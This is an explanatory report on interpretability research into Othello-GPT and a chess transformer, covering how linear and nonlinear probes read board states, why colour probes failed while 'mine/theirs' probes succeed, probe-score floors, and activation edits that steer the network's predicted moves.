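# Othello and chess models whose internal variables differ from the game's variables

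## Board games, move-predicting networks and probes

In the early 2020s, researchers began to train small neural networks on records of board games and examine the numbers inside them. Such a network receives a list of moves, without the board or the rules, and learns to predict the next move. After training, it nevertheless contains a record of where the pieces are, which researchers can extract and edit.

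That record need not use the terms people use to describe the game. A person watching Othello would say that a square holds a black or white disc. The disc's colour is a game variable, a quantity that people use to describe or generate the data. An internal variable is a quantity that the network encodes and uses in its computation. Board games are well suited to studying how the two relate because researchers can work out every game variable exactly at every move.

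### The rules of Othello

In Othello, two players, Black and White, place discs on an eight-by-eight board. The columns are labelled a to h and the rows 1 to 8, starting at the top. The game begins with four discs in the centre, black on d5 and e4 and white on d4 and e5, and Black moves first.

Every move in Othello must capture at least one of the opponent's discs. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* call this "outflanking". The player puts a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of the opponent's discs, along a row, column or diagonal, has one of the player's own discs at each end. The player then flips all the discs in between, which changes their colour.

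The Federation's sample game opens with Black on c4. Row 4 now runs black, white, black from c4 to e4, so the white disc on d4 flips to black. White has one disc left, on e5, and can legally reply on c3, e3 or c5. White plays c3. The diagonal from c3 through d4 to e5 now runs white, black, white, so the disc on d4 flips back to white. It has changed colour twice in two moves, although neither player placed a disc on d4.

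A player must move if they can outflank at least one disc; otherwise they lose the turn and the opponent moves again. The game ends when neither side can move, sometimes with squares still empty, and whoever has more discs wins. Four of the 64 squares are full from the start, so a game lasts at most 60 moves.

### Games as lists of tokens

A language model works on tokens, the units its input is divided into. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) gave their Othello network a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The sample game above becomes a list that begins c4, c3. (Their paper letters the rows instead of the columns, so its square names do not match the Federation's.) The network receives only index numbers, which do not indicate that c3 and c4 are neighbours.

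The list also omits who moved. Each token stands for a square "irrespective of which player placed it" (*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, 2026). Counting moves gives the player to move, but if the list leaves out passes, the count goes wrong after the first one. Accounts differ on whether the vocabulary includes passes. Li and colleagues count 60 words, while the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda lists a 61st token for passing in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*.

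Occupied squares are easy to identify from a list of moves, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its token has appeared. A disc's colour is much harder to determine, because it depends on every capture that has flipped it, and a disc placed at one edge of the board can flip discs near the other.

Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Training did not reward good play, but the network, which they called Othello-GPT, learned the rules well enough that its first choice of move was illegal in only 0.01% of the positions they tested. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained a second network on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves. On sequences absent from its training games, its error rate was 0.02%. Memorised games could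 not explain those legal moves, and a record of the board was the obvious candidate.

In the chess notation "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", White moves a pawn to e4, Black answers with a pawn to e5, and White moves a knight (N) to f3. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, fed such strings to a transformer one character at a time, with a vocabulary of 32 characters. This example makes 13 tokens, counting spaces and full stops. It gives the knight's destination but not its starting square, so a network that predicts legal continuations has to infer the starting square. Chess pieces never change colour, though, which makes the board easier to track than in Othello.

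### Transformers and recurrent networks

A transformer keeps one vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each position in its input. This vector is called the residual stream, and in Othello-GPT it has 512 numbers. It starts as a learned vector for the token at that position, and each layer (Othello-GPT has eight) then adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

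Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions: a head takes part of the stream at earlier moves and adds a transformed version to the stream at the current move. Neurons then work on each position separately. A neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds a vector of its own, scaled by the result. The neurons of one layer make up its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. In the notation of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, lightly simplified, layer $l$ does this:

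$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_{h} \text{Att}_{h}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x^l$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h$ runs over the attention heads. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next move. Researchers call all the intermediate numbers activations.

A programmer would track an Othello board with a loop that updates it after every move. A transformer instead has to compute the board after every move in parallel, using a fixed number of layers.

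A recurrent network is closer to the programmer's loop. It keeps a single vector, its state, and updates it each time a token arrives. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, write the update as

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0,$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current token and $h_t$ is the new state. If the network must later repeat a sequence, everything it needs has to fit into the state it holds when the sequence ends.

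### Probes

To find out what the activations contain, researchers use a separate, much smaller model called a probe. They run the network on many games, save the activations, and compute the true board with an ordinary program. Then they train the probe to predict the board from the activations, keeping the network fixed, and test it on games that weren't used to train the probe.

A linear probe for one square of an Othello board has the form

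$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx).$$

The matrix $W$ holds one row of weights for each class, for example black, white and empty. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For chess, Karvonen needed 13 classes per square, one for empty and 12 for the six kinds of piece in two colours.

A nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer in between:

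$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x)).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. That small step lets the probe combine features before it classifies, which no weighted sum can do.

A nonlinear probe's extra power makes a good score harder to interpret. In Nanda's extreme example, a strong enough probe could extract only the list of moves from the activations and then compute the board from those moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about the nonlinear probes in the original Othello work. A linear probe can compute much less on its own, so its success is better evidence of what the network represents.

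Even a linear probe can score well without detecting the computation it is meant to test for. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be right about 53% of the time on the Othello data of Li and colleagues. One that ignored flips and assigned each disc the colour of the player who placed it could also get many squares right. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore compares probe scores with a floor, the score that a predictor can reach from simple facts about the input without the computation under test. Only the part of a score above the floor can count as evidence for that computation.

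Even if a probe can read the board from a network's activations, and the network did compute the board, later layers might ignore it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. The paper lists three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a feature: it carries information about the feature (the only condition a probe score bears on), it affects behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it can be wrong.

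### Interventions

An intervention addresses the second condition. The researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In the sample game after Black's c4, White can legally play c3, e3 or c5. If the disc on d5 were white instead of black, c5 would be illegal because it would capture nothing, c3 and e3 would stay legal, and b3, d3 and f3 would become legal. A researcher can keep the list of moves unchanged, alter the activations so that the probe reads a white disc on d5, and let the remaining layers run. If the predictions shift from c3, e3 and c5 to b3, c3, d3, e3 and f3, the network was using what the probe read.

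Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until a nonlinear probe's output matched the new board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead added a vector from a linear probe to the residual stream. This simpler edit is easier to trust, because a powerful search over activations can push a network far from its normal operation.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding a vector makes sense as an edit only if the network stores the feature in a suitable form. The linear representation hypothesis claims that networks encode features as directions in activation space, the space in which each activation is one coordinate. On this picture the activation vector is roughly a sum,

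$$x \approx a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots,$$

where each $v_i$ is a fixed direction that belongs to one feature and $a_i$ is the strength of that feature for the current input. A linear probe can then read the feature, and a researcher can change it by adding or subtracting some of $v_i$.

Csordás and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode some features as directions in activation space, from a strong version, that they encode all features this way. A single clear counterexample refutes the strong version but not the weak one.

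There is reason to expect a transformer to store features as directions, because its layers read the residual stream through weighted sums and write to it by addition, which makes such features easy for later layers to pick up. If the hypothesis holds, researchers can also trace a feature back to the heads and neurons that produced it, since the stream is a sum of everything the earlier components added and any linear readout of it splits into one contribution per component. Most methods for studying networks rely on this and could miss a feature stored in some other form.

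### Different variables and different codes

Anyone who trains a probe has to choose what it should predict. For a board game, the obvious choice seems to be the board that the program stored when it generated the games. In Othello, that program labels every square black, white or empty, and these labels make up the absolute board.

The same position can also be described by the relative board, which labels each square mine, theirs or empty from the point of view of the player to move (some papers write "yours" or "opponent" for "theirs"). The first two moves of the sample game show how much the descriptions can differ.

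| Position | Player to move | d4, absolute | d4, relative | d5, absolute | d5, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | white | theirs | black | mine |
| After c4 | White | black | theirs | black | theirs |
| After c3 | Black | white | theirs | black | mine |

The disc on d4 flips twice but its relative label never changes, while the disc on d5 never flips and its relative label changes every turn.

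We cannot tell from the rules of the game which description a network will use. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) adopts a common definition of a "world model" as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. A network that represented the relative board and the player to move would meet this definition as fully as one that represented the absolute board.

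When a linear probe for the expected variable does badly, the network may still hold all the information the researcher was looking for. It may encode a different variable linearly, in which case a linear probe works once it is given new labels. For example, researchers first probed Othello-GPT for black and white pieces, but the network encodes pieces as "mine" and "theirs".

The network may instead hold the expected variable in an unexpected code, in which case new labels do not help. Csordás and colleagues describe such a case in small recurrent networks that had to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks held the expected variables (which symbol came first, which came second and so on), but stored several of them along the same directions at different magnitudes, which the paper calls an onion representation. This is a little like writing the digits 4 and 7 as the single number 4.7,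 where a reader has to subtract the 4 before reading the 7 at its own scale.

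## Why probes for black and white failed on Othello-GPT

### The first probes

Li and colleagues built Othello-GPT to study whether language models, which predict the next token, only memorise which tokens tend to follow which or also represent the process that produces them. Othello-GPT has eight layers with eight attention heads each. Cao, Hindupur and Ba, who studied the same network four years later in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), report that it has 25.3 million parameters.

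The original team trained one version on the 20 million random games and another on championship games, in which people had presumably played to win. The team collected 140,526 championship games from two websites and used four fifths of them for training, so the second version had less than a hundredth as much training data as the first.

They then tested both networks on games that neither had trained on, checking at every step whether the most probable next move was legal. Before training, that move was illegal 93.29% of the time. Training on championship games reduced this to 5.17%, and training on random games to 0.01%. This measure is fairly lenient because it ignores every move except the most probable one. Cao and colleagues added up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves and found that it grows during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. Still, a network whose most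 probable move is almost never illegal has to keep track of captures somehow.

To look for a representation of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations after each layer, and held out 20% of the data for testing. Predicting only whether a square was occupied would have been too easy, because occupancy is a linear function of the input tokens.

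Their results, with error rates turned into accuracies and only the best layer shown, were these:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Trained on championship games | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Trained on random games | 79.6% | 98.3% |

Linear probes were only about six percentage points more accurate on the network trained on 20 million games than on a network with random weights. For nonlinear probes, the difference was almost 24 points.

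The two kinds of probe also differed in how their error changed across layers. In the network trained on random games, the nonlinear probe's error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the last. The linear probe's error was 21.9% after the first layer, reached its minimum of 20.4% after the third and rose to 23.1% after the last, so a weighted sum could not recover what the middle layers added.

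The untrained network is a control for whether the nonlinear probe computes the board by itself. Random weights still preserve some information about the moves, so a probe that computed the board by itself should have done well on the untrained network too. The probe scored 74.6% there, so training must have put something into the activations that it needed. The probe may still have done the last step of the computation itself.

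The nonlinear probe on the championship network reached only 90.6% accuracy, and Nanda remarks that this network seems to have a much worse model of the board. But it was trained on far fewer games than the other network, and those games followed a strategy, so comparing the networks doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Later work on the relative board mostly uses the network trained on random games, which this report calls "Othello-GPT" from here on.

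Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". Edits made through the nonlinear probe changed the network's predictions to match the new board, which gave them another reason to take the probe seriously.

### Two explanations and a prediction

Only a nonlinear probe could read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, which has two possible explanations. The model might store each disc's colour in a form that no direction captures, and later layers might use it in that form. Or it might store simpler features as directions, and the probe's hidden layer might combine them into the colour.

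Nanda leaned towards the second explanation before starting work, though he took the successful edits as moderate evidence for the first. He cared about the answer because his own methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis.

Nanda later learned that Chris Olah, a pioneer of this kind of research, had predicted that the probe was computing the colours from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original study, thought the network's representation was truly nonlinear. Researchers often call a result obvious once they have it, so it's useful to know that informed people disagreed about this one beforehand.

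### A neuron that switched colours

Nanda found the answer in about 20 hours of work, without training better probes. He began by looking at parts of the network more or less at random. Some attention heads took information only from every other previous move, and so from only one player's moves. This was the first clue, though he recognized it only in hindsight.

He then tried activation patching, which uses two inputs that differ in one detail. The researcher runs the network on both and copies activations from one run into the other to find out which activations carry the effect of that detail.

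Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second list that differed only in the last move, which was a7 instead of a8. (Square names here follow the official notation, while Nanda letters the rows and numbers the columns from zero.) The move a3 is legal after the first list but illegal after the second. He copied activations from the first run into the second and checked whether the score for a3 recovered.

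Most neurons made little difference, but neuron 1393 in layer 5 (the sixth layer, counting from zero) restored 75% of the effect on its own.

To learn what activates this neuron, he ran the network on 50 games, about 3,000 positions, and looked at the 30 positions where the neuron was most active. In some of them b4 held a black disc and c5 a white one, and in others the colours were reversed. Within a single game the neuron was active on alternate moves, but it tended to be active on odd moves in some games and even moves in others, which made no sense in terms of black and white.

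He then swapped black and white on every second board and averaged the boards again. The average now clearly showed that when the neuron was strongly active, b4 held a disc of the player who had just moved and c5 held a disc of the player about to move. If a3 is empty, these two discs make it a legal move along the diagonal. The neuron also raised the score of a3 directly.

A few other neurons he checked looked tidy on the recoloured boards and messy on the original ones. At that point he wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based".

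The natural next step was to train a linear probe on recoloured boards. Nanda thought that would be more trouble to program, so he kept the labels black, white and empty and split the moves instead. He trained one probe only on positions with Black to play, another only on positions with White to play, and a third on all positions. He used four million random games, took the activations from one late layer and left out the first and last few moves of each game, where the network behaved oddly. (This made the task somewhat easier than the original one.)

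The two separate probes, one for Black's turns and one for White's, were each almost perfect. The probe for Black's turns also worked fairly well on White's turns once its "black" and "white" answers were swapped, though less well in the corners. The direction that separated black from white in one probe was nearly opposite to the direction in the other.

So the information was there in linear form all along. The direction that meant "black" on one move meant "white" on the next.

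### Colour as a product

A little algebra shows why this defeats a linear probe. For a disc on some square, let

- $c = +1$ if the disc is black and $-1$ if it is white,
- $t = +1$ if Black is the player to move and $-1$ if White is,
- $m = +1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move ("mine") and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent ("theirs").

A disc is mine when its colour matches the player to move, so

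$$m = c \times t.$$

Since $t$ is $+1$ or $-1$, its square is 1. Multiplying both sides by $t$ gives

$$c = m \times t.$$

In the sample game after Black's c4, for instance, d5 holds a black disc and White is to move. That makes $c = +1$, $t = -1$ and $m = -1$, which is "theirs" from White's point of view. There are only four cases:

| Disc | Player to move | $c$ | $t$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
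| black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| white | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| white | White | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose that the network stores $m$ along one direction and $t$ along another, and has no direction for $c$. A linear probe for colour can then only form a weighted sum

$$s = \alpha m + \beta t + \gamma,$$

and answer "black" when $s$ is positive and "white" when it is negative. To be right about black discs, it needs

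$$\alpha + \beta + \gamma > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -\alpha - \beta + \gamma > 0.$$

Adding these gives $2\gamma > 0$. To be right about white discs, it needs

$$-\alpha + \beta + \gamma < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha - \beta + \gamma < 0,$$

and adding these gives $2\gamma < 0$. No number is both positive and negative, so no choice of weights works. Logicians call this function exclusive or (XOR): the answer depends on whether two things agree, and neither of them tells you anything without the other.

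A weighted sum can get three of the four cases right. For example, $m + t - 1$ fails only for a black disc with White to move. But researchers train probes to minimise cross-entropy, not to maximise the number of correct answers. Cross-entropy is a penalty that depends on the probability the probe gives to the true class, and it is large for confident mistakes. If the four cases are equally common, neither $m$ nor $t$ is correlated with $c$, and the penalty is lowest when all three weights are zero. The trained probe then gives black and white equal probability for every disc.

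A nonlinear probe has no such trouble. The product of $m$ and $t$ can be written as

$$c = |m + t| - 1 = \text{ReLU}(m + t) + \text{ReLU}(-m - t) - 1.$$

The formula gives $+1$ when $m$ and $t$ agree, because their sum is $2$ or $-2$, and $-1$ when they differ, because their sum is zero. If we set $m = 0$ for empty squares, it gives $0$ for them. The probe needs only two hidden units per square and a constant to compute this. It also needs $t$, which the network can easily supply because it receives each move's place in the list, and odd and even places normally belong to different players.

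Nanda suggested that the original nonlinear probe had learned to work out a square's colour by reading "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and taking their exclusive or. He did not examine the probe's internals to check. The algebra shows that the probe could have worked this way, and the later probe scores fit the idea well.

The algebra also explains the two separate probes. In positions with Black to move, $t = +1$ and $c = m$, while in positions with White to move, $t = -1$ and $c = -m$. Within either group, a linear probe for colour is therefore a linear probe for ownership, but the two groups need opposite weights. When researchers train one probe on both groups, the opposite weights cancel.

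The algebra doesn't explain why the network stores the relative board, however, because each of the three variables is the product of the other two. If the network had stored $c$ and $t$ along directions instead, a linear probe for black and white would have worked the first time, and one for "mine" and "theirs" would have failed.

The network probably represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" because Othello's rules are the same for both players. As Nanda points out, swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's. In relative terms, the move to a3 is legal for either player if a3 is empty, b4 is theirs and c5 is mine. If the network used black and white instead, it would need one condition for Black's turns and another for White's, and would have to check whose turn it is before applying either. The relative board roughly halves the number of patterns to detect, though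 no one has shown that this is why training produced it.

### Probes for mine and theirs

Nanda had used separate probes as a shortcut. In the paper that followed, Nanda and colleagues trained a single linear probe per layer on all moves and changed only the labels, from black, white and empty to mine, theirs and empty. They used the original team's released weights, so any difference in the scores had to come from the probes. They trained the probes on 3.5 million games, although the probes stopped improving after about 100,000 samples, and tested them on 1,000 other games.

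They reported these accuracies, in per cent, for eight points along the residual stream:

| Point in the stream | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^0$ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| $x^1$ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| $x^2$ | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| $x^3$ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| $x^4$ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| $x^5$ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
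| $x^6$ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| $x^7$ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

A linear probe trained to classify squares as black, white or empty stays near 75% accuracy at every layer. Accuracy rises to 99.6% when a linear probe instead classifies pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, which is higher than the nonlinear probe's accuracy on black and white.

The first row is probably misleading, though, because the mine/theirs column seems to start one layer later than the others. In the paper's notation, $x^0$ is the stream before any layer has acted, when it contains only the latest move and its place in the list of moves. That is too little information to give the 91% accuracy shown for mine/theirs. The two black/white columns start where one would expect, just above the 61.8% scored by always picking the most common state for each square at each move number.

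A replication by Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, supports this reading. They trained a network with the same number of layers and heads as Othello-GPT on random games, then ran linear probes with both sets of labels. With the labels mine, theirs and empty, the probes' accuracies after layers one to eight were 90.8, 94.8, 97.1, 98.3, 99.1, 99.5, 99.5 and 99.5%. These match the last column of the table to within a tenth of a percentage point, if that column also begins after the first layer.

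After one layer, the fair comparison is about 75% for the linear probe on black and white, 89% for the nonlinear probe on black and white, and 91% for the linear probe on mine and theirs. Correcting the last column by moving it down one layer doesn't change the main result. The linear probe for mine and theirs still scores higher than the nonlinear probe for black and white at every layer where both have a score.

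Layer numbering causes similar confusion elsewhere. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that accuracy passes 99% at the end of layer four. If it counts from zero, as Nanda does, layer four is the fifth layer, which agrees with both sets of figures.

Nanda and colleagues report 34 to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network, while Li and colleagues had earlier found 71 to 73%. The earlier figures are the safer baseline, because a trained probe should do at least as well as one that always answers "empty", and 34 to 37% is worse than that.

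Nanda and colleagues had studied a single set of weights, so the relative board might have been an accident of one training run. Hazineh and colleagues found the same pattern in a network they had trained themselves, where black/white probes were between 74.9 and 75.8% accurate at every layer.

They also trained smaller networks, with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads. The smallest, with one layer and one head, still chose a legal move about 95% of the time, and the larger ones passed 99%. Linear probes could read the relative board from all of them. Probe accuracy after the first layer was similar in networks with one, four and eight layers, so it was roughly 91% in the one-layer network. Even a very small network can apparently compute a rough relative board, but the one-layer network may not use it, since editing the board did not steer its moves.

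Garg repeated the comparison in 2026 on the released network, with 1,000 new random games. The linear probe scored 74% on the black and white labels and 98.6% on the mine and theirs labels. Garg also trained nonlinear probes, which add a hidden layer, on both sets of labels. The hidden layer raised the black and white score to 89% but did not improve the mine and theirs score, which was 98.5%.

That 89% is well below the 98% in the earlier studies. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the original work, and treats the scores as lower bounds. But the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was nearly perfect with the same small training set. We should expect this if a probe can read ownership directly from the model's activations but has to learn to compute colour.

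Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the original measurements. Colour is a nonlinear function of Othello-GPT's activations, but it was a mistake to infer from this that the network stores the board nonlinearly, because the probes had tested only one description of the board.

### Where the 75% comes from

A rough calculation suggests that an accuracy of 75% is not evidence that the network had even an approximate representation of black and white.

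A probe that always predicts "empty" is right about 47% of the time. After $k$ moves, a board has $4 + k$ discs and $60 - k$ empty squares, so an average of 30 of the 64 squares are empty over moves 1 to 59 of a full game. Garg measured 46% on new games. Li and colleagues give a figure of 52.95% for this probe, which they list among error rates but imply in a footnote is the accuracy. The disc count shows that it is the error rate, so the 53% accuracy stated earlier is wrong.

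Now imagine a probe that identifies every empty square and tosses a coin for the colour of every disc. It would score about

$$47\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 53\% \approx 73.5\%.$$

This is only an estimate, but it is very close to the measured scores. The linear probe reached 73.3% on the untrained network and between 74 and 76% on trained networks in the three later studies. Nearly all of the apparent success at reading black and white comes from the empty squares, which are easy to find from the list of moves.

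The scores slightly above 73.5% don't require a direction for colour either. Every move adds a disc to the mover's side and flips at least one more, so the player who has just moved tends to own more than half of the discs. A probe that detects only whose turn it is can therefore predict colours slightly better than chance. Assigning each disc the colour of the player who placed it also improves accuracy. Such shortcuts may also explain part of the 79.6% in the original study, the highest score anyone got from a linear probe for black and white.

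### Which player is "mine"

Papers on Othello-GPT do not all define "mine" the same way, which can make their results look inconsistent. Hazineh and colleagues and Garg use it for the colour about to play. Nanda and colleagues define it by timestep, with black as "mine" at odd timesteps and white at even ones. Black moves first, so if moves are numbered from one, "mine" would mean the player who has just moved. However, Nanda pairs odd positions with black to play, which fits a count that starts at zero and makes "mine" the player about to move. In his first notes he used the opposite signs, with $+1$ for the opponent's discs, because he had not yet settled on a convention.

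The choice of which player $t$ stands for doesn't affect the results. If $t$ stood for the player who has just moved, $t$ and $m = c \times t$ would both change sign, and "mine" and "theirs" would trade places. Swapping two rows of a linear probe's weights would then keep its accuracy the same. The product $m \times t$ wouldn't change, because the two sign changes cancel, so a linear probe for black and white fails under either convention.

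The two conventions stop being equivalent when a player has to pass, because the player who just moved also moves next.

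## Tests that Othello-GPT holds and uses the relative board

Passes affect few positions, and most of the evidence for the relative board does not depend on them. Two larger concerns are that simple facts about the moves might account for much of the probe's 99% accuracy, and that later layers might not use the information the probe reads.

### A floor without flips

To measure how much of the board a predictor can get right without computing flips, Garg drew up three lists of facts about a square, each longer than the one before. The shortest holds only the square's position and the move number. The middle one adds whether any of the last four moves was on that square, who made it, and how far away the latest move was. The longest adds whether anyone has ever played there, which player it was and how many moves ago. It describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. Garg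 trained several kinds of predictor on each list, some linear and some nonlinear, and kept the best. These are the accuracies, in per cent, next to those of probes on Othello-GPT:

| Predictor | Black/white/empty | Mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always "empty" | 46 | 46 |
| Position and move number | 62 | 62 |
| The same, plus recent moves | 66 | 66 |
| The same, plus who placed each disc | 80 | 81 |
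| Linear probe on the network | 74 | 99 |
| Nonlinear probe on the network | 89 | 98 |

The predictor in the fourth row is the baseline for testing whether the network computes flips. Its 80% accuracy comes largely from empty squares. On occupied squares it gets only 64% of the colours right, compared with about half for a coin toss, so a network that computes flips could do much better.

To place a probe's score within that room, Garg uses a normalised score,

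$$U_H = \frac{A_H - A_O}{A_I - A_O}.$$

Here $A_H$ is the accuracy of the probe, $A_O$ is the floor, and $A_I$ is the ceiling, the best accuracy that the full input allows. (For continuous quantities, Garg uses the share of variance explained instead of accuracy.) In Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. A score of 0 means the probe did no better than the floor, and a score of 1 means it got everything right.

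For the linear probe on black and white, this gives

$$U_H = \frac{0.74 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = -0.30.$$

The probe did worse than a predictor with no access to the network. The nonlinear probe on the same labels scores $(0.89 - 0.80)/0.20 = 0.45$, and the linear probe on the "mine" and "theirs" labels scores 0.92.

The comparison behind the $-0.30$ is a little unfair to the linear probe, because the best floor predictor used decision trees, which can combine facts in ways that a weighted sum can't. When Garg made every predictor linear, the black/white floor dropped to 0.76 and the normalised score rose to $-0.07$, so the probe was still slightly below the floor.

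The floor for mine and theirs stayed at 0.80 in the linear version. Garg's list records whether the player to move or the opponent placed a disc, so a predictor has to multiply by the turn to get black or white. A linear predictor of black and white therefore probably has the same exclusive-or problem as the linear probe.

Garg also gave a linear probe both the list of facts and the activations, to see what the activations add. Compared with the facts alone, accuracy barely changed for black and white (76.8% to 76.7%) but rose from 80.8% to 98.9% for mine and theirs. The activations therefore gave the linear probe nearly all the ownership information that the placements lacked, but nothing more about colour.

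The 45% for the nonlinear probe is a lower bound, because Garg's training set was small. Using the original study's 98.3% accuracy in the formula gives about 92%, as high as for the linear probe on mine and theirs. This figure is rough because it combines results from different test games, but it suggests that the other 55% isn't missing from the network.

All these scores depend on which facts the floor includes. Garg points out that including a rule of thumb for flips would raise the floor and lower the scores. A matched comparison by Cao and colleagues depends less on this choice. They collected 1,000 moves that each flipped exactly one disc, and paired each with another legal move by the same player in the same position. The second move did not flip that disc or change anything on any line through it. Who placed the disc, and when, was the same in both cases, but the probe's score for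 "mine" minus its score for "theirs" on that disc differed by 14, enough to change the odds by a factor of about a million. The probe must therefore be picking up what the latest move did to the disc.

### Editing the board

A probe can read a variable very accurately along a direction that the network does not use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows this in a test built on a hidden Markov model (a random process whose states an observer cannot see directly). It compared an ordinary least-squares probe with one that penalises large weights. On new data, the ordinary probe's error was about a tenth of the other's, but edits along its direction had virtually no effect on the output. Edits along the penalised probe's direction mostly worked.

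When Li and colleagues wanted to edit Othello-GPT's board, they had only a nonlinear probe and so no direction to add. They used gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, but kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations:

$$x' = x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

$B'$ is the desired board, which differs from the real one in a single square. $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and that board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. After several steps, the probe outputs the new board.

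The intervention changed the residual stream only at the latest move, so later layers could still bring in information about the original board. In one example, the next layer restored the old colour. The edit was therefore repeated after each subsequent layer. Starting after the fourth layer worked best. Starting earlier disturbed layers that did not yet hold a reliable board, and starting later left too few layers to turn the new board into new moves.

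Nanda and colleagues replaced the search with one addition per layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v_d,$$

where $v_d$ is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on the chosen square. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, they added the "mine" direction. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction.

Both teams measured success by comparing the $N$ legal moves on the new board with the network's $N$ most probable moves. They counted one error for each illegal move among the network's $N$ and one for each legal move missing from them.

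In the earlier example, d5 changes from black to white after Black's c4. The five legal moves on the new board are b3, c3, d3, e3 and f3. An unedited network would rank c3, e3 and c5 first, followed by two more or less arbitrary squares. If neither of those two is legal, the top five contain three illegal moves and miss three legal ones, for a total of six errors. Most edits make less difference. Those in Li and colleagues' benchmark added or removed about two legal moves on average.

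The average number of errors over 1,000 test positions, as Nanda and colleagues report it, was:

| Edit | No intervention | Gradient edit, nonlinear probe | Vector addition, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two lists of moves have the same length, so for every illegal move in the network's list, a legal one is missing. Errors therefore come in pairs, and an average of 0.10 errors per flip means that at least 95% of the flips produced no error. For erasing by vector addition, at least 99% of the interventions produced no error.

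The edits also worked on boards that could not have appeared in the network's training data, so remembered games cannot explain the results. Li and colleagues made a second set of 1,000 cases from positions that legal play cannot reach, and the average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Erasing a disc also creates a situation that legal play cannot produce, because the list of moves still contains a move to the square that is now supposed to be empty.

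Vector addition also worked late in the game. On 1,000 positions from the second half, it reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which shows that the board still affects the final prediction. There was some reason to expect it to fail there, because from about move 30 onwards Nanda and colleagues often found the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This suggests that the network has a shortcut that doesn't need every square.

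### What the edits decide

The two methods did about equally well on flips, but the error count doesn't show whether the model represents discs as black/white or mine/theirs. On Black's turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "theirs" to "mine", and the same moves become legal.

The gradient edit should also work if the network stores only the relative board. Suppose that the probe computes colour as the plain product $c = m \times t$, and reads ownership $m$ and turn $t$ along the directions $v_m$ and $v_t$. The gradient of colour with respect to the activations is then

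$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x} = t\,v_m + m\,v_t.$$

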